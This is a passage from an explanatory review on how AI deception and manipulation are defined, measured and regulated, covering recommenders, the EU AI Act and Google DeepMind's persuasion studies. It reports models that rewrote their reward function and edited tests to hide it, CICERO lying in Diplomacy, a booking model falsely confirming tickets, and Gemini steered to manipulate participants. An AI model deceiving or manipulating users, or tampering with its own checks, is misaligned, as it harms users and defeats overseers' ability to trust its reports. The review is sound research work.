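| A single false denial while exploring | Deceptive, read literally | Not deceptive | Depends on the agent's belief |
| Repeated denials from an outdated database | Deceptive, read literally | Not deceptive, if the database explains them | Not deceptive, if the agent believes the database |
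| A text predictor repeats a myth | Error | Deceptive | Depends on its belief and on potential gain |
| A denial that turns out to be true | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive, if the agent believes otherwise |

The survey would probably exclude the exploring agent anyway, since its three signs of strategic behaviour require a pattern. It uses the same signs to distinguish deception from what Michael Hicks and others called "bullshit" in 2024, meaning text produced without regard for its truth. Human liars differ from bullshitters in attitude, since they care about the truth enough to hide it. The survey instead bases the distinction on whether the speaker gains reliably or by luck. If a chatbot's indifference to the truth regularly makes it more popular, and popularity affects whether its developers keep it in service, this pattern can meet the survey's criteria for deception.

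### Intent in the design

Starace and colleagues look for intent in how people built a system. They propose grading research on deceptive AI by risk, in a scheme modelled on the biosafety levels of biological laboratories. To decide which systems the scheme covers, they adopt Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition of deception, but they assess intent "at the design level". They count an outcome as intentional if the system has its architecture in order to produce that outcome.

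This approach works well for a deceptive game character that Starace and Soule built. One component takes a profile of what a player wants and reverses it. A second component gives advice that would suit someone with the reversed profile. Someone who tested only the second component might conclude that it was trying to help, because it acts as though the reversed profile were correct. The deception comes from combining the two components, which the designers did in order to deceive. They report that 95.8% of the deception worked through misdirection rather than invented facts, although the players in the experiment were also language models.

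The design-level test fails in the case of the support agent because it excludes the kind of accident the 2021 paper was about. The shop wanted tickets closed and never planned for its agent to deny refunds, so under this test there was no intent and therefore no deception.

Starace and colleagues recognise that deception can arise without design, and discuss Meinke's tests as an example. Another example is among the studies they use to try out their scheme. Carson Denison and others rewarded models for simple ways of gaming an objective, such as agreeing with the user, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function and edited tests to hide the change. Starace and colleagues put this research at their highest risk level, and note that the evasion emerged through generalisation rather than explicit optimisation. Denison's team arguably designed the training to find out whether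 this would happen, which could not be said of the shop.

They also argue that developers are responsible for a system's deceptive function even if they don't know about it. This accountability rule is reasonable and would cover the shop. But it doesn't require intent, because the shop would be responsible for failing to understand its own system.

### Whether "deception" implies a mind

Another objection is that the word "deception" suggests a mind with something to hide, so calling a system deceptive may persuade people that it has one. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn against describing AI systems in mental terms without justification in research on "scheming", where a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have.

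They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers thought she was combining words to describe something new, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for similar results, systematically analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs of repeated demands for an orange. He may have been making signs almost at random until he got what he wanted.

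Kenton and colleagues can reply that they already disclaim any view about the system's mind, as biologists do when they call a firefly's flash deceptive. But this disclaimer is easy to forget. Park and colleagues say their interest is more behavioural than philosophical, yet they call Meta's game-playing system CICERO "an expert liar" that engaged in "premeditated deception".

Their evidence comes from the board game *Diplomacy*. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England to defend it there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. The order of the messages counts against CICERO having made an honest promise and later changed its plan. It doesn't establish premeditation in the human sense, because a system that chose each message separately for its effect on the game could have sent the same sequence.

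One of Park and colleagues' two defences against the charge of anthropomorphism is that AI systems may really have beliefs and goals. Many philosophers are functionalists, who think that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, regardless of what the system is made of. On some versions of this view, CICERO has goals if attributing goals to it best explains its behaviour. Other versions also require internal representations with a particular structure, which behaviour alone can't establish.

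The other defence is that deception by AI systems is a concern even if they have no beliefs. Some researchers think that language models only play roles. Park and colleagues reply that a model can learn to adopt a deceptive role and do harm by it. Others regard language models as "stochastic parrots" that predict words without understanding them. Park and colleagues argue that even then, some predictions leave people with true beliefs and others with false ones, and researchers can measure the difference.

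This second defence justifies studying the behaviour, but not necessarily calling it deception. "Systematically misleading" would describe it without suggesting a mind. But that phrase also covers a model that merely repeats a common myth, so anyone who used it would still need a way to say that a system had learned a falsehood because it was rewarded.

Summerfield and colleagues keep intent in the concept of deception, which they describe as one agent *attempting* to mislead another with untrue information. They want better evidence before anyone claims that an AI system has done this, so they ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and state what a more mundane explanation would predict. Claims that use a functional definition should meet the same standards. If the shop suspects its support agent of deception, it needs more than a few striking transcripts.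 It should also count how often the agent denies refunds when denials bring no extra reward.

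## Manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions of manipulation also differ on intent and on whether manipulation has to be hidden or harmful. Carroll and colleagues compared earlier definitions, including Kenton and colleagues', and found four criteria among them: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They asked how to measure each one, then built their own definition from all but harm.

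One of their examples is a video recommender trained to maximise watch time. It might steer people into a ten-part series because many of them will feel compelled to finish it once they have put a few hours in, even if they aren't enjoying it.

### Four tests of one recommender

The recommender has an *incentive* to exploit viewers' sense of obligation, because doing so raises its reward in training. On a causal influence diagram, this appears as a path from the recommendation, through the sense of obligation, to the watch time. But another path runs through the viewer's enjoyment, so testing only for an incentive also flags a recommender that keeps people watching with good films. A recommender may also not act on its incentive, for example if it is half-trained and hasn't learned that people feel obliged to finish a series.

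Carroll and colleagues use *intent* to pick out systems that pursue their incentives reliably. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about the system's mind, so even a lookup table could have intent if it contained the output of a good planner.

Kenton and others later described agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, which suggests a possible test. The company could retrain its recommender on simulated viewers who stop watching a series as readily as anything else. If the new version recommends series far less often, the old one probably favoured them because they kept people watching. This wouldn't show whether the old version planned ahead or had just learned to repeat what was rewarded,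 and researchers haven't agreed on a test that would.

A further difficulty is that any behaviour can be read as the pursuit of some objective. For a behaviour *x*, one can always define

$$f(x) = 1, \qquad f(y) = 0 \text{ for every } y \ne x,$$

and a system that does *x* is then maximising *f*. Carroll and colleagues suggest counting only objectives that are much simpler to describe than the behaviour itself. "Keep people watching" sums up thousands of recommendations in three words. If a recommender hooked one viewer on one evening and otherwise chose at random, its supposed objective would have to single out that evening, and would be about as complicated as the record of what it did. They think such a system is probably not manipulative.

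*Covertness* depends on how aware people are of the specific ways a system is trying to change them. Viewers know that the service recommends videos to get them to watch. They may not know that it favours series, or why, and it is unclear which of these facts they would have to be unaware of for the influence to be covert. Asking viewers what influenced them is unreliable, because they can be wrong and tend to say yes when asked about a particular influence. Researchers could instead measure how well viewers understand the system, but even its designers may not fully understand it.

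*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a woman watched 60 minutes of video an evening before she joined a service and now watches 100. Similar people watch 80 minutes on a service that simply lists the newest videos first, and 110 on a rival service with its own recommender. Compared with these three baselines, the recommender has added 40 minutes, added 20 or taken away 10. Her old habits are a poor baseline because people change anyway, but nobody has established which alternative should count as the absence of a recommender. Someone must also judge whether the extra minutes made her life worse, and harm is even harder to judge when the recommender has changed her politics.

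Whether the recommender counts as manipulative changes as each criterion is added to the previous ones. In every row below, the recommender is rewarded for watch time.

| Case | Incentive | + intent | + covertness | + harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It suggests a series by chance, early in training | Manipulative | Not | Not | Not |
| It has learned that series hold people, and a notice explains this | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not | Not |
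| There is no notice, and the series is a language course that the viewer is glad to have finished | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not |
| There is no notice, and the viewer regrets ten lost evenings | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

The covertness column applies Carroll and colleagues' own definition, under which a system manipulates if it intentionally and covertly "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human". The words "as if" let the definition cover systems that never had a training objective. Carroll and colleagues leave harm out partly because people would disagree about it, and partly because some political and commercial advertising seems to threaten autonomy without doing measurable damage. Leaving it out means that the language course counts as manipulation.

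A more cautious rule would treat all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues think this is easier to justify where the stakes are high, but it would also classify a tutoring system as manipulative if it chose the order of maths exercises to change what students know.

Outsiders would find even the narrower definition hard to apply to a real service. Companies have little reason to give researchers access, and studying a deployed system without permission typically breaches its user agreement. Researchers can simulate viewers instead, but then the result depends on how well they have modelled changes in people's preferences.

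### Hidden influence and careless influence

Carroll and colleagues require covertness because they think someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and refuses but is influenced anyway has been coerced. Neither description fits very well when a viewer reads the notice, wishes she could stop and watches the next episode.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) makes the best-known case that manipulation must be covert. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. People who find out that they have been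 manipulated feel "played".

Susser and colleagues apply this to *nudges*, changes to the setting of a choice that make people more likely to pick one option. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is visible and helps people think, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

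Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be entirely open. He borrows an example from Moti Gorin in which Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his aim. She relapses and loses the promotion. Susser and colleagues would call this only an attempt at manipulation, since they hold that people who know about an influence can take it into account, but the influence works on Wilson even though she knows about it.

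Klenk recognises that dropping the requirement that manipulation be covert creates a problem. Open influence looks like coercion if the target goes along unwillingly, and if she goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. His solution is that manipulators are careless about whether they give people reasons. He later renamed this the indifference view, because "careless" suggested someone lazy, and many manipulators plan thoroughly. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They don't choose what to share with the aim of revealing reasons to their readers.

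Susser and colleagues, who were writing about people and companies that use technology to exploit others, require an intention to influence. If nobody at the video company planned to exploit viewers' sense of obligation, this definition covers the recommender only if the recommender itself has intentions. Klenk requires only that the influence isn't accidental, and Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* mentions recommenders and generative AI in connection with this view.

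A recommender trained only on watch time isn't trained to give viewers good reasons, so the indifference view appears to cover nearly everything it does. Suppose it shows a viewer an accurate and helpful film review because reviews lengthen sessions. The review gives her a good reason to watch the film, but the recommender didn't select it for that purpose. Carroll and colleagues' definition would also cover this case if she didn't know why the review was shown, but the indifference view would cover it even if she did.

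Susser and colleagues hold that the deeper harm of manipulation is to a person's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, objects that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, researchers would have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy, rather than infer it from the manipulation.

### What a better-informed person would endorse

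Another approach ignores how an influence works and looks only at where it leaves people. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, compares what people believe and choose after reading an AI system's text with what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in these conditions if:

1. she has been presented with all the publicly available information that bears on the question or choice; and
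2. she has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

A person in these conditions doesn't have to understand all the information or reason well. Tarsney sets the standard this low so that researchers can put real people in roughly the same conditions and see what they conclude. A standard of perfect rationality would require someone to decide what a rational person would think.

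A statement is *deceptive* if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplement will help her sleep, and would settle on 40% after reading all the evidence. An advertisement that raises her estimate to 70% is deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. An article that lowers her estimate to 10% is also deceptive, because although it moves her in the right direction, it leaves her 30 points away from 40% when she started 10 points away.

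A statement is *manipulative* if it tends to make someone choose an option that, from the semi-ideal position, she would consider worse for her actual circumstances than what she would otherwise have chosen. A recommendation that keeps a viewer up is manipulative if she would otherwise have gone to bed and, on informed reflection, thinks that would have been better. This is true whether or not the recommender intended the effect, and whether or not a notice disclosed it. Recommending the language course is not manipulative if she would endorse taking it.

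Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI systems than people apply to each other. People tolerate a carmaker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one, because they expect such omissions and can allow for them. An AI system could tailor selective truths to millions of readers, and perhaps choose them far more skilfully than a human advertiser.

He thinks Kenton and colleagues' benefit condition is too narrow if it refers to the training objective, and that inferring objectives from behaviour brings back the problem of attributing preferences to machines. He makes a similar complaint about Carroll and colleagues' "as if" wording. He also thinks covertness is inessential, since an advertisement can manipulate people who know what it is for.

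Tarsney's definitions have some odd consequences. Someone committed to a conspiracy theory might read all the evidence and still believe the theory, and a true statement that shook her belief would then count as deceptive. Tarsney accepts a standard based on the reader's own judgement because the alternative could justify paternalism, such as hiding evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

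The definitions also don't separate deception from error. Tarsney treats hallucination as a problem of capability and deception as a problem of alignment, but a hallucination that readers tend to believe would usually meet his definition of deception. Private facts cause a different difficulty. When Williams and colleagues' booking model falsely told users that they had a ticket, only the model could see the error message showing that they didn't. If "available" means publicly available, a user in semi-ideal conditions still wouldn't know about the error and might well believe the model, so one of the clearest cases of deception by a language model might not count as deception.

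To measure misleadingness directly, researchers would have to compare people's initial beliefs, their beliefs after reading the system's output and the beliefs they endorse after a long investigation. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for even one model, which is unrealistic when companies can cheaply produce many variants. He therefore proposes *defensive systems*, AI models trained to detect misleading statements and attach the missing context. A defensive system could add the competitor's award to the carmaker's advertisement. It could also look for patterns across everything a particular model or company produces.

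He would support these systems with rules for "extreme transparency". Anyone publishing AI-generated text would have to disclose which model wrote it, the prompt and the full unedited output. Readers could then see whether a campaign had asked for a misleading message or had quoted a fair one selectively. AI companies could enforce this through their own records as long as people reach powerful models only through those companies' services. This would be much harder if anyone could run such models privately.

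Tarsney argues that a defensive system might be effective against a more capable deceiver, because people are generally easier to lead towards the conclusions they would reach on reflection than away from them, and because liars have to keep their stories consistent. He admits that this advantage isn't absolute, since a dangerous system might need to deceive someone only once or twice. A defensive system would also have to be accurate and politically neutral, so someone would have to check its training for the kind of bias it was supposed to correct.

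### The European Union's ban

Lawmakers in the European Union had to choose among these criteria when they wrote the AI Act. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell or use an AI system that:

1. deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
2. has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
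3. thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
4. causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

"Objective or effect" means a regulator doesn't have to prove a company meant to distort anyone's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even without an intention to manipulate. The word "purposefully" fits awkwardly with this, because it suggests that someone, or something, had a purpose.

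The ban requires covertness only for subliminal techniques, but it always requires harm, which Carroll and colleagues left out of their definition. The video recommender would probably not be banned if it only made people lose some sleep, but it might be if it kept someone with an eating disorder watching videos that encouraged her to starve herself. In either case, the regulator would need to know what the viewer would otherwise have done, which raises the baseline problem again.

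The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on how it interprets this and the Act's other prohibitions. The formal version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), followed on 29 July. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* reports that the Commission connects the ban on manipulation with existing broadcasting law, which already forbids subliminal advertising, and expects the ban to help prevent harmful AI-driven advertisements.

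Earlier drafts of the ban drew criticism for covering too little. Cohen (2023) used Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation to assess the original proposal and found that it rightly targeted hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but was still poorly designed for the threat. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) wanted "harm" to include harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion.

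In June 2023 the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the draft EU AI Act, but Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, complained that Parliament had not defined them. They proposed using Carroll and colleagues' criteria to identify "purposefully manipulative" techniques. A system would then count as purposeful if it behaved as though it were planning, so a strategy that a recommender learned by itself could qualify. They also warned against relying too heavily on covertness, citing Klenk's point that guilt trips can manipulate people openly.

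Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A recommender might gradually change what someone likes, and that person might not act on the new tastes until months later, perhaps on a different service. The final wording still refers to distorted behaviour and to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, so a regulator would have to trace that later decision back to the recommender.

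## Frameworks for harm from AI persuasion

An organisation can start with the ways people might get hurt and work back to the causes, without first defining manipulation. DeepMind researchers took this approach in December 2021 in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which sorted 21 risks into six areas and marked each as observed or anticipated. Four of the six people who had defined deception and manipulation by language agents that March (Weidinger, Kenton, Gabriel and Irving) also co-wrote this paper.

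### Where the taxonomies put deception and manipulation

Weidinger and colleagues list deception under misinformation in their taxonomy of harms. Citing Kenton and colleagues, they suggest that a model's output may count as deception if it causes a false belief, but Kenton and colleagues' definition also requires that the model gain something from it. In one of the taxonomy's invented examples, a chatbot tells a user that people in the UK drive on the right. A driver who believed this could crash, but the chatbot would gain nothing, so Kenton and colleagues would call the statement an error. The distinction doesn't matter much in a list of harms, because the crash is just as bad either way.

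Weidinger and colleagues also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. If the answers people act on are false at these rates, 1% and 50%, the more accurate model misleads people more often only if they act on a share of its answers more than 50 times as large. It could still do more harm if people trusted it with more serious questions.

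Manipulation appears in two places. The first is malicious use, which Kenton and colleagues had left out of their paper. A fraudster might have a model imitate a victim's relative, or simulate the victim's replies to find out which message would work best. The second is human-computer interaction, where the chatbot itself manipulates the user. The main worry there is privacy. In the example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot says it depends on her mood and asks how she is feeling.

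Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, revised the list and gave "nudging, deception or manipulation" in conversation its own entry. They still classed this risk as anticipated, and their evidence that systems could learn such behaviour was Facebook's 2017 negotiating agent. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines many such lists, used the revised taxonomy as a starting point, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited.

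### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) examines how a chatbot's words could change someone's mind, which the taxonomies don't cover in much depth. Its 20 authors, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, included Kenton and Everitt from the 2021 paper.

They use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into two kinds. *Rational persuasion* relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A system's output is *manipulative* if:

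1. the system presents it in a way likely to shape, reinforce or change users' behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
2. it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and
3. this is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rational persuasion and manipulation often occur together. A fitness coach may explain the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about his body. El-Sayed and colleagues think that sound decisions take relevant emotions into account, so rational persuasion can involve emotion. They treat an argument in technical language that the listener can't follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, even if the argument is accurate.

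*Outcome harm* results from what a person ends up believing or doing. Rational persuasion and manipulation can both cause it. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues list eight types of outcome harm: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. *Process harm* is the damage that manipulation, but not rational persuasion, does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, even if the outcome is good.

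AI companies had mostly tried to prevent bad outcomes, for instance by banning content that encourages self-harm. But outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore concentrated on the process of persuasion, which a developer can study without knowing what will happen to each user. They also expected this to prevent many bad outcomes, on the grounds that people whose reasoning has been undermined are more likely to choose badly. Researchers can test this last claim.

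### From a feature of the model to a harm

El-Sayed and colleagues describe six mechanisms by which a model persuades and the model features that contribute to each. They rank the mechanisms by how likely each is to cause process harm.

| Mechanism | Some contributing features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False claims of expertise, posing as a human, realistic unlabelled synthetic content | Higher |
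| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats, empty promises | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", a human name, simulated emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
| Altering the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, selective facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to her views or personality | Lower |

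Personalisation ranks lowest because a speaker can also tailor good reasons to a listener. If someone wants to reduce her carbon footprint, telling her that the train pollutes less than the car respects her judgement. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, as when a system uses fear on someone it has identified as anxious.

Suppose a company that sells burglar alarms offers an assistant on its website. A user mentions that she lives alone. The assistant stores this detail, then describes a single burglary across town as a wave of break-ins near people like her. El-Sayed and colleagues call this fearmongering, which includes presenting isolated incidents as trends. Her exaggerated fear interferes with her judgement, which is a process harm even if she buys nothing. If she takes out a contract she can't afford, she also suffers an economic harm.

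The company could use a classifier, a model trained to recognise particular kinds of text, to flag such messages. The company could then block them or penalise them in training. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. But if there really had been a wave of break-ins, an accurate warning might read much the same as an exaggerated one, so a classifier given only the text could flag the accurate warning or miss the exaggerated one.

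El-Sayed and colleagues discuss other remedies, including telling the model not to manipulate, having testers try to provoke manipulation, training on human or AI feedback, and inspecting the model's internal workings. They acknowledge that instructions are easy to give but unreliable, and that human raters may miss manipulation or even reward it, since flattery is pleasant. Inspecting the model wouldn't expose anyone to its persuasion, but they caution that researchers can't yet interpret large networks well enough to rely on this.

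The danger also depends on context. Age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject can make a person easier to persuade, as can the timing of a message. Political, legal and financial conversations are particularly sensitive, as are those with a companion chatbot. Manipulation can be dangerous even where persuasion is difficult. People seldom give up their core political beliefs, but manipulation that changed them might do more harm.

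### What happened to benefit and intent

Kenton and colleagues would call the burglary message manipulative only if the user responded to it in a way that benefited the assistant. The 2024 definition covers the message if text of that kind is likely to sway people by undermining their judgement, even if this user doesn't respond and the assistant gains nothing.

This makes the definition easier to apply, because a reviewer can judge the text without seeing the reward log or knowing why the user acted as she did. It also covers text predictors, since a guilt trip that a model copies from someone's messages can be manipulative even though the model gains nothing from it. But the definition no longer distinguishes habits that training rewards from accidents, so it is less useful to designers deciding what to fix.

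Intent is also missing from the 2024 definition, although El-Sayed and colleagues introduce that definition with Susser and colleagues' account, in which manipulation is intentional and covert. Susser was also a co-author of the 2024 paper. They don't explain why they dropped both requirements. They may have left out intent because they were classifying outputs.

Besides the shared authors, there is some direct evidence that the 2024 framework descends from the 2021 paper. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the earlier paper for the threat to end a conversation unless the user complies. They also take up its discussion of peer pressure, but argue that an AI system can't belong to anyone's peer group, so they replace peer pressure with "social conformity pressure", which includes telling a user that her friends would disapprove. Both papers also list guilt, fear and gaslighting, but this is weaker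 evidence because both drew on Noggle's encyclopedia entry.

The 2024 definition itself seems to owe more to other work, including a 2022 article on AI persuasion by Dehnert and Mongeau. One sign is that threats fit it badly. Kenton and colleagues had a separate clause for pressure, which covers an honest threat to stop talking to someone, but the 2024 definition does not. The framework lists threats as a manipulative strategy, even though an honest threat misrepresents nothing and need not exploit a bias.

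### Experiments with more than 10,000 people

In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues were developing tests in which a model would try to persuade paid participants to do something harmless, such as downloading a fake virus. Such tests are awkward to design because people who expect persuasion will be on their guard. A cheaper kind of test uses only models. In OpenAI's *Make Me Say*, one model has to get another, which plays a human, to say a secret word without making it suspicious.

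In 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. That November it published a report on Gemini 3 Pro under the framework. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind the company's results and adds new ones. Weidinger is one of the two senior authors. The paper builds on the 2024 framework and doesn't cite the 2021 definitions.

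The nine studies had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each person considered a question about public policy, investment or health, and gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned more about it in one of three ways:

- **Explicit steering:** they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
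- **Non-explicit steering:** they talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** they read a set of cards that favoured one side, without using AI.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one of which involved money. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment. In the investment studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen mix of a safe fund and a risky one. The charities, funds and food supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

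The table shows where the differences between conditions were statistically significant.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Agreed to a further step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No difference |
| Investment | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering did best | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No difference | Both AI conditions beat the cards |
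| Health | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards | Explicit steering beat the other two | No difference | No difference |

The model's weak results on health may be partly due to the health cards, which quoted reviews from a supposed focus group. People may have found these reviews more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

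Results from one country didn't carry over well to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to take the actions offered, even though their existing views were less likely to have strengthened, so a study that measured only beliefs would have missed the difference in actions.

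Akbulut and colleagues report the size of each effect as an odds ratio relative to the cards:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}/(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{cards}}/(1-p_{\text{cards}})},$$

where each *p* is the proportion of people who changed. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. An odds ratio alone therefore can't show whether a model is dangerous enough to cross a safety threshold. That also depends on how many people would have changed anyway, how many people the model talks to and what they do as a result.

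### Whether manipulative tactics worked

In the policy studies, another language model checked Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where Gemini had not been told to use them. Using the tactics more often made no significant difference to any of the four policy results.

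Particular tactics did not consistently predict changed beliefs or actions either. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the world around them. These correlations are weak evidence about cause. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons, and revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The model may also have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

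This evidence therefore gives little support to the expectation that preventing process harm would also prevent many bad outcomes. A developer can't assume that a model that uses fewer manipulative tactics will change fewer minds. On the 2024 account, manipulation is still harmful because it wrongs people even when it fails.

One reason may be that much of the persuasion came from facts and arguments. Gemini could use both in either AI condition, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. They cite large experiments from 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and others, which found that the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than personalisation or model size. A model could therefore be very persuasive and still score well on a test that counts only manipulative tactics.

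Akbulut and colleagues also cite work that found AI models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade. These findings don't show whether the models manipulated their listeners or gave them better reasons.

A changed belief is not necessarily a harm either. Google DeepMind's studies counted participants as influenced whether the model moved them towards a better choice or a worse one. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of outcome harm is therefore a measure of influence. They had good reason to measure only influence, since it would be unethical to do participants real harm.

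The studies also do not test whether mistakes in training lead a system to manipulate people by accident, the question Kenton and colleagues began with, because the researchers gave the model its goal. Non-explicit steering comes closest, since the researchers told the model to persuade people but did not ask for the tactics that appeared in 8.8% of replies.

### Warning people during the conversation

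If developers can't remove manipulation from a model's replies, an interface might point it out to the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled online study. The interface, DISARM, labels manipulative messages, highlights the wording responsible, and explains how the tactic works and what hidden aim it may serve. It also tracks tactics over the whole conversation.

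Smith and colleagues made several changes after interviewing 12 people who had tried a prototype. The participants noticed short labels attached to the chatbot's messages but hardly used a detailed panel beside the conversation, so the researchers removed the panel. The prototype's chatbot was also so blatant that people saw through it without help and had little reason to read the explanations. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

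In that experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. On average, those who received DISARM's warnings shifted their beliefs towards the objective 78% less than those who did not. They also rated the advice as more biased, and the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

This gives some support to Susser and colleagues' view that people can allow for an influence once they know about it, and to Tarsney's proposal to have AI systems add missing context to misleading text. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so distrusting it was always the right response. The experiment doesn't show whether people would also reject good advice if the interface mistakenly flagged it. A notice that the chatbot had a hidden agenda might have produced much of the effect without any explanation of its tactics.

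Hidden aims are harder to disclose outside the laboratory. Smith and colleagues chose their chatbot's objective, so they knew what to disclose. They point out that manipulation can also arise from training, without malicious instruction. If a chatbot learned to flatter users because users rated flattering answers more highly, an interface could label the flattery, but the chatbot's developers might not know of any aim behind it.
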